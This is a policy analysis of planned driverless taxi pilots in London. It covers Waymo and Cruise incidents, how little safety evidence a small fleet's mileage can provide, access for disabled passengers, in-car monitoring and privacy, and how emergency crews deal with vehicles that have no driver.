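### Incidents and recalls

A fleet with a good average safety record can still have a fault that affects all its vehicles. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles because of software that had led to collisions with road barriers, according to the *Robotaxi Open Letter* from a drivers' union. That December it announced another recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses. The same month, many of its cars stopped and blocked junctions in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

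Waymo temporarily suspended all its freeway rides in 2026, according to Highways News' *Transport adviser issues driverless taxi safety warning*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has looked into a collision with a child. Lorinc reports in *Western City* that the car braked heavily but knocked the girl down, and that she got up and returned to the kerb.

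The crash statistics already include any collisions among these incidents, so the two are consistent. But the incidents show that the software can fail in situations most people would handle easily. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for a human driver. VCA therefore cannot assume that a car that can handle difficult junctions can also handle a flooded road.

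The most serious case involved Cruise, a former subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the incident. British officials will also rely heavily on companies' own reports, so they should obtain the vehicle's recordings after any serious crash.

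### How London differs

The London Assembly reported in October that Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, had questioned the operators' "bold safety claims" when he spoke to its transport committee. It said the committee was not convinced that American results would apply to London's complex roads.

Wolmar argues that avoiding collisions is a very narrow definition of safety. He has a point, because Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches its car. If a cyclist swerved around a stalled robotaxi and a van hit her, that crash would not count. Waymo leaves out such crashes because police records also leave them out for human drivers, but robotaxis could cause more of them if they stop unexpectedly more often than human drivers do.

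London's streets are slower, narrower and more winding than those of American cities built on a grid, and they have more pedestrians and cyclists, according to The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads* (2026). British pedestrians are also allowed to cross most roads wherever they like. Wolmar doubts that a cautious car could ever get through the crowds outside Holborn station. If he is right, the car would be a poor taxi and would hold up other traffic, but it would not necessarily be dangerous.

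Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick told the committee that a system may detect some groups, such as children, less reliably than others, according to an automated summary of the hearing in Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026). He said developers must therefore train their systems on a representative range of people. Waymo's results for pedestrians are encouraging, but they do not show whether every group benefits equally.

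Experience on British roads is still limited. In April, Waymo said its staff had driven tens of thousands of miles in London to prepare for autonomous testing. On 27 June, one of its cars hit a motorbike while turning right across oncoming traffic on the Old Kent Road, according to O'Malley (2026) in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*. A single collision gives almost no information about the crash rate, though many people online treated it as proof that the technology was dangerous.

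#### A safer starting point

British drivers are also harder to beat on safety than American drivers. Britain had 1,633 road deaths in 2024, according to provisional figures reported by Advanced Driving. With traffic of roughly 330 billion vehicle miles a year, that is about one death for every 200 million miles, compared with one for every 80 million in the United States.

Suppose a robotaxi had 80% fewer deaths per mile than American drivers, or one every 400 million miles. If it had the same death rate in Britain, that would be only 50% lower than the rate for British drivers. It might do better, because some of the things that make British roads safer, such as lower speeds, would help the robotaxi too.

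### What a small pilot can measure

To show that it is at least as safe as average, a fleet must drive about three times the average distance between events without having one, as in the earlier example of injury crashes. This is because the 95% upper limit on its event rate after *n* miles without an event is about 3/*n* per mile. The table applies this rule to the 2024 casualty figures, assuming a fleet of 15 cars that each drive 100 miles a day.

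| Outcome | British average | Miles needed with none | Time for 15 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | One every 202 million miles | 606 million | About 1,100 years |
| Death or serious injury | One every 11 million miles | 34 million | About 61 years |
| Any reported injury | One every 2.6 million miles | 7.7 million | About 14 years |

These distances are rough. National figures count a crash between two cars once, although both cars were in it, and they include motorways, where injuries are rarer. Correcting for both would shorten the distances, but 15 cars would still not drive far enough to provide useful evidence about deaths.

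Driving each car more miles a day would shorten the wait a little. Waymo says its American fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day for each of roughly 3,000 cars. At that rate, 15 cars would still need more than seven years for the injury test. A fleet of 100 would need just over one year for the injury test, but 87 years for the same test for deaths.

Even a fleet with 80% fewer injuries than average would have only a 55% chance of passing the test by driving 7.7 million miles without hurting anyone. An injury during the pilot would therefore not show that the cars were unsafe, and officials would need more miles to reach a conclusion.

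A pilot could reveal serious danger sooner. At the national rate, 15 cars should injure someone about once every five years. With average drivers, the chance of those cars having three separate injury crashes in one year would be about one in 700. But if injuries were three times as common on the streets they used, the chance would be about one in 37. DfT would need a good estimate of the human crash rate on those streets to judge how worrying three crashes were.

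Officials will learn more from frequent events. The call for evidence on safety principles suggests near misses and minor traffic infractions as early signs of danger, but researchers have yet to show how well these predict injuries. Consistent reporting would make data on these events more useful. Jang found that companies' written accounts omitted some injuries and airbag deployments recorded elsewhere in the same reports, so DfT should ask for structured data as well as descriptions.

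The pilots could also test whether a foreign safety record applies in Britain. Waymo could report how often its cars brake sharply, stop unexpectedly or ask for remote help in London, and give the same figures for similar streets in San Francisco. If the rates were close, officials would have more reason to rely on Waymo's American crash record. If London's rates were several times higher, officials would have reason to keep the fleet small, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

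## Disabled passengers, personal safety and the emergency services

Passengers rely on drivers for much that crash statistics don't measure. Drivers load wheelchairs, help blind people find the car, call an ambulance if someone collapses and pull over for fire engines. A company that removes the driver has to do these things another way.

Ministers expect disabled people to benefit. In April 2026 the Department for Transport told Parliament that the services had the potential for "widening access to transport". Six months later, the London Assembly's transport committee found that the cars on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and that companies proposed to run them without a driver to help older or disabled people get in safely. Both could be right, because a blind person who can walk to the car may gain some independence from a service that a wheelchair user cannot board.

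### What the Act requires

Section 87 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires permit holders to publish reports. It also requires DVSA, before deciding on a permit, to consider how far granting it would improve understanding of how to design and provide automated services for older and disabled passengers.

This duty is about learning, so it does not guarantee that disabled people can use the service. Part 5 sets no minimum share of accessible vehicles and does not require a company to provide anyone to help. DVSA could take into account that a fleet had no wheelchair-accessible cars and still grant the permit.

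Even a minimum share of wheelchair-accessible cars would not ensure equal service. If free cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their density. If one car in ten can take a wheelchair, the nearest suitable car will be about 3.2 times as far away on average, or more than six miles when other passengers' cars come from two. This difference would appear in waiting times but not in the size of the accessible fleet.

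The Department for Transport's guidance goes further than the Act. The department expects applicants to explain how disabled people will book, contact the operator and get in and out of the vehicle, including in an emergency. Applicants must also provide for assistance dogs, and record and investigate every problem that disabled passengers raise about these matters. DVSA can turn a company's promises into permit conditions, which would make them much easier to enforce.

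The contents of the published reports are less clear. In its *Government response*, the Department for Transport (DfT) envisaged an annual report of safety incidents and complaints, with basic figures on vehicles, miles and journeys. Respondents to the consultation wanted the reports to include waiting times, the share of journeys made by disabled people and the number of trips that use a ramp or lift. A low number of ramp or lift trips could mean that few wheelchair users wanted the service or that few could use it, so companies should also publish the number of requests they could not meet. DfT already expects them to record these requests and why they could not meet them.

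### The accessibility advisory panel

The Department for Transport set up a panel to advise it on accessible services. In its *Role Profile* (2025), published to recruit members, the department hoped that "new and novel approaches to vehicle design" would let people travel in different ways. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles lists ten members, including transport researchers, a designer of accessible shared vehicles and the head of an NHS service that helps people return to driving. The panel aims to meet for about two hours every six to eight weeks. Its first task is guidance for the pilots and guidance on what permit holders should report.

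The panel cannot block a permit, because its advice does not bind DVSA and it has no formal role in decisions. DfT published its guidance for applicants on 31 March, before the panel was due to start meeting, so the panel had no chance to influence the guidance that the first companies are using to prepare their applications.

Panel members meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and they may not pass papers outside their own organisations. These restrictions may encourage frank advice, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether DfT follows it. Publishing the panel's recommendations with DfT's replies would solve that problem without naming speakers.

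When officials presented the timetable for the Act to the Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee (DPTAC), one of DfT's older advisers, its members discussed "the human aspects of accessibility requirements". Many disabled people's worries about robotaxis concern these aspects.

### What disabled people and researchers say

Many disabled passengers rely on drivers to help them find the taxi, carry luggage or use a ramp. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, fears that this help will disappear, as it has on some trains. But some drivers wrongly refuse to carry guide dogs, and Gaunt called the removal of that risk "an exciting prospect" (Giles, 2026, *Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people*).

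The owner of a self-driving car could exclude dogs through the terms of service or charge for cleaning up hair, even without a driver to turn them away. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University in Indiana, questioned whether companies would have systems to ensure that their cars accepted guide dogs. The present ban on refusing guide dogs is aimed at drivers and minicab firms, so a permit condition would be the clearest way to preserve that protection in self-driving cars.

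Williams also described taxi drivers turning people away for having a wheelchair, even when they could fold it and move to a seat by themselves. A robotaxi might serve those passengers better than a reluctant driver. But Williams thinks companies use such benefits to deflect criticism, which Williams calls "the disability diversion", and that the greater need is for accessible public transport.

London has that need. Highways News' *TfL lacks “depth and nuance” when engaging with disabled travellers, report suggests* says that the city has 1.2 million disabled residents and that the Assembly's transport committee has called TfL's efforts to improve access "surface level". Private investment in robotaxis would not otherwise pay for lifts at stations, so robotaxis and lifts do not compete directly for money. Williams also accepts that some people would still need a taxi to reach even a fully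 accessible station. The argument is therefore a better reason to keep improving public transport than to reject robotaxis.

A decline in black cabs would threaten wheelchair users more directly. London's black cabs must be wheelchair accessible, and their trade presents this as an advantage over automated cars, TaxiPoint reported. If inaccessible robotaxis drove many cabs out of business, wheelchair users would have fewer vehicles they could use. Hina Bokhari, a London Assembly member, has mentioned claims that some operators abroad carry wheelchair users free, according to TaxiPoint. Free travel would help only if accessible cars were available when people needed them.

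#### Evidence from blind passengers

Giles notes that robotaxi companies publish stories about blind and partially sighted people who have benefited from their services. These stories are good evidence that some blind people value the rides, but not of how well the service works for blind people in general, because the companies choose which stories to tell. The companies are unlikely to feature a blind passenger who could not find the car or got out on the wrong side of a busy road.

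London's supervised service could provide better evidence now. Wayve's licensed drivers could record each time they left their seat to guide a passenger, load a wheelchair or carry a bag, and what would have happened if they had not. This would measure the help that passengers could lose. It would miss people who never booked because the cars were unsuitable, so Uber would also have to survey disabled customers who chose something else.

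#### Disabled people outside the car

Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer whose work focuses on disability, told Giles that driverless systems often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. A car that makes this mistake may still avoid the person, but it could predict their movements badly, since a cyclist usually travels faster and is less likely to come down a dropped kerb. Wilk gave no error rate. VCA could check for this by including different wheelchairs and mobility scooters in its spot tests.

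### Three journeys without a driver

#### A wheelchair user goes home from hospital

Passengers who have to stay in their wheelchairs cannot travel in the Ford Mustang robotaxis now on trial. If a passenger can move to a car seat and the wheelchair folds, somebody still has to put it in the boot. Wilk said he had visited driverless research laboratories in Bristol and was surprised by how little thought researchers there had given to getting a wheelchair into the vehicle.

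A pod designed around wheelchair users might eventually be the best option, but one without a driver's seat is unlikely to get vehicle approval yet. For the pilots, companies would do better to automate an existing wheelchair-accessible van and add a powered ramp and a way to secure the chair. The ramp would have to be very reliable. If it failed once in every 100 uses, a passenger who used it to get in and out on ten trips a week would face a failure about every five weeks.

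Some companies are considering passenger assistants, who would ride in the car and help but not drive. Respondents to DfT's consultation pointed out that disabled people who cannot drive might be able to do this work. To keep costs down, companies would probably offer an assistant only on request.

An assistant may be alone with a passenger who physically depends on them. In the consultation, 122 of 139 respondents wanted assistants to have the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. In April, the Department for Transport was still exploring whether to change the rules to allow more than a basic check on assistants. It should decide before the first assistant starts work.

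If the van breaks down, control room staff can talk to the woman but cannot lift her out. The company's safety plan should provide for getting her out and completing her journey, which will require another accessible vehicle and trained staff close enough to reach her.

#### A passenger falls ill

A passenger who feels faint can call the control room, but one who has lost consciousness depends on somebody noticing. The Department for Transport requires operators to have effective systems for detecting and responding to problems with passengers, and officials will examine the monitoring equipment. The department has not set a maximum time for staff to notice a problem or answer a call.

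Remote staff may struggle to tell whether a passenger is ill or asleep. If they saw someone slumped in the seat, they would probably speak to the passenger over the intercom and call an ambulance if there was no reply. They would then have to decide whether the car should stop and wait or continue to a hospital. Stopping is usually simpler for the ambulance crew, who need an exact location and a way to open the doors.

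It is unclear whether the 24-hour rule for reporting injuries to DVSA covers a heart attack that the journey did not cause. DfT's list of critical incidents is not exhaustive, so DVSA could ask companies to report such cases and how long staff took to respond.

#### A passenger feels threatened

Without a driver, passengers no longer risk being assaulted by one, but they may still be in danger from another passenger, a stranger who gets in or someone outside. If a man stands in front of the car and bangs on the bonnet, a cautious automated driving system will stop and may stay there, whereas a human driver might reverse away. Remote staff can call the police, speak to the man and suggest another route for the car, but they are not supposed to drive it.

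DfT requires safeguards in the passenger compartment, "such as CCTV or other monitoring", and suggests a panic button but does not require one. After an incident, the company must keep a record of it for at least three years. Victims should be able to see the data where data protection law allows.

Coercion is much harder to detect. A local authority told DfT that many areas train taxi drivers to spot signs of exploitation, and asked who would do this in a driverless car. A teenager travelling with an adult who controls them may be too frightened to press a button, and may tell a remote worker that everything is fine. Remote staff would need training to recognise coercion. DfT initially expects them to have only basic criminal record checks.

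The Assembly's committee said it "did not hear convincing proposals" for protecting passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. Companies could fairly easily answer the criticism about assaults and medical emergencies by letting DVSA send actors on unannounced test rides and by publishing how quickly staff responded. Coercion would remain difficult to address because a camera may have nothing obvious to record.

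### The privacy cost of cameras

Cameras could help on all three journeys, but they would also record who passengers travel with, what they say and where they go. One emergency services respondent wanted the cars to send live video to a control room.

Watching every passenger would take a lot of staff. In the earlier example, 50 robotaxis carried passengers about 3,300 miles a day. At an average of 10 miles an hour, that would produce 330 hours of cabin video a day. If each worker watched one cabin at a time for eight hours, the company would need about 42 people a day, almost one for every car. Companies are therefore more likely to have staff watch several screens, use software to spot unusual behaviour, or look only when a passenger calls. Looking only when a passenger calls is the most private option, but it would help an unconscious passenger least.

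The three-year record-keeping rule covers safety-related incidents, so it does not require companies to store every passenger's video for that long. A company could keep footage of journeys where something went wrong and delete the rest within days. This would preserve most of the safety benefit, though a passenger who took weeks to report an assault might find the evidence gone.

Passengers also need to know who can see the recordings. The Department for Transport suggests background checks for call-centre workers who handle personal data. Under the 2024 Act, bodies that receive information through a permit's data-sharing conditions commit an offence if they disclose it or use it for another purpose without authority. The offence does not cover footage that stays within the company, so passengers must rely on general data protection law there. The department warns police officers who obtain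 a pilot vehicle's records that these may be more detailed than an ordinary car's.

A private hire operator asked for national standards on in-car video. These seem worth having, since so few Londoners trust the companies with their data. Passengers would benefit most from being told in a simple notice, before they book, whether anyone is watching live, whether the car records sound and when the company deletes the recording.

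### How emergency crews deal with an empty driving seat

Police officers can wave at a driver or knock on the window. For driverless cars, DfT has written separate guidance for the police, fire and ambulance services.

| What the crew needs to do | How it should work | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the car | Look for sensors, or check the number plate against the operator's list or the national vehicle record | The car needs no outside marking, and the record does not show whether the system is driving |
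| Direct it | Use blue lights, sirens or hand signals, which the car must understand | Temporary hazards may look different each time |
| Stop it | Follow the operator's instructions or call its emergency contact, who may be able to stop the car remotely | The call takes time and needs a working connection |
| Get in | Use the operator's instructions for opening the car and freeing trapped people | Instructions may differ between companies |
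| Move it | Take manual control or have the car towed | Whoever takes control is liable for its movements |
| Hand it back | Follow the operator's procedure and check that the system has resumed control | A mistake could leave the car blocking the road or make it move unexpectedly |

The DfT recommends a single emergency contact who is available whenever the cars are operating or parked in a public place. It has not said how quickly that person should answer. If a robotaxi blocked a fire engine, the crew could lose several minutes finding the number, proving who they were and waiting for help.

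DfT expects companies to train first responders through documents, online sessions or workshops. If the three groups planning London services each used different controls, crews would have to remember three procedures under pressure. A standard way to stop and open any driverless car would be safer, and it would be easier to introduce before the fleets grow. One developer suggested that DfT follow several American states, which require companies to prepare plans for dealing with first responders.

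The rules are looser for the test cars already in London. The Department for Transport (2026) told the Assembly that its code of practice encourages companies to work closely with the emergency services but is not legally binding. Investigators and courts may still consider whether a company followed it.

#### What changed in April 2026

In April, Lightwood announced the only change to the draft permit regulations, which lets emergency services share more information about the vehicles. A fire brigade might learn from an operator how to disconnect a car's high-voltage battery and where to cut its bodywork safely. Without the change, passing these instructions to a neighbouring brigade might have been an offence under the Act's limits on disclosure. The draft allowed the release of information about safety incidents, but these instructions are not about an incident.

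The change does not require companies to supply the information. DfT hopes that permit holders will provide it voluntarily and help with training. If they do not, DfT will consider stronger rules under the full Act. In the meantime, each applicant's incident plan should cover access, trapped passengers and the car's electrical layout, and DVSA could make sharing that plan with local crews a permit condition.

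After an accident, a permit holder operating without a safety driver must make the police report that a driver would ordinarily make. Police can share this report with victims. DfT says the company must provide any special cables or software that officers need to read the car's data.

#### Incidents involving emergency services

A representative of the emergency services told DfT that automated vehicles abroad had obstructed fire stations, blocked emergency routes and interfered with crews at work. The representative doubted that the vehicles could reliably interpret firefighters, cones and temporary signs, and wanted formal risk assessments before any permit was issued. The warnings are serious because emergency crews would have to deal with these problems. However, DfT's summary gives no cities, dates or numbers, so it doesn't establish how often robotaxis delay crews or whether ordinary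 cars do so as often.

The Assembly's committee also heard about "disjointed interactions with emergency services". During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Averages could mislead here because a fleet might give way properly to thousands of fire engines and then block several streets at once during a single emergency.

Operators' reports may miss some of these delays, because a company might know that its car stopped for four minutes but not that an ambulance was behind it. DfT has invited the police and other enforcement agencies to report incidents through an online portal, and it welcomes feedback from all first responders. Fire and ambulance services could record each delay from the first day of a pilot, noting its length, the vehicle involved and whether the emergency contact answered. They should record delays caused by ordinary cars in the same way,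 so that DVSA can tell whether robotaxis cause worse delays.
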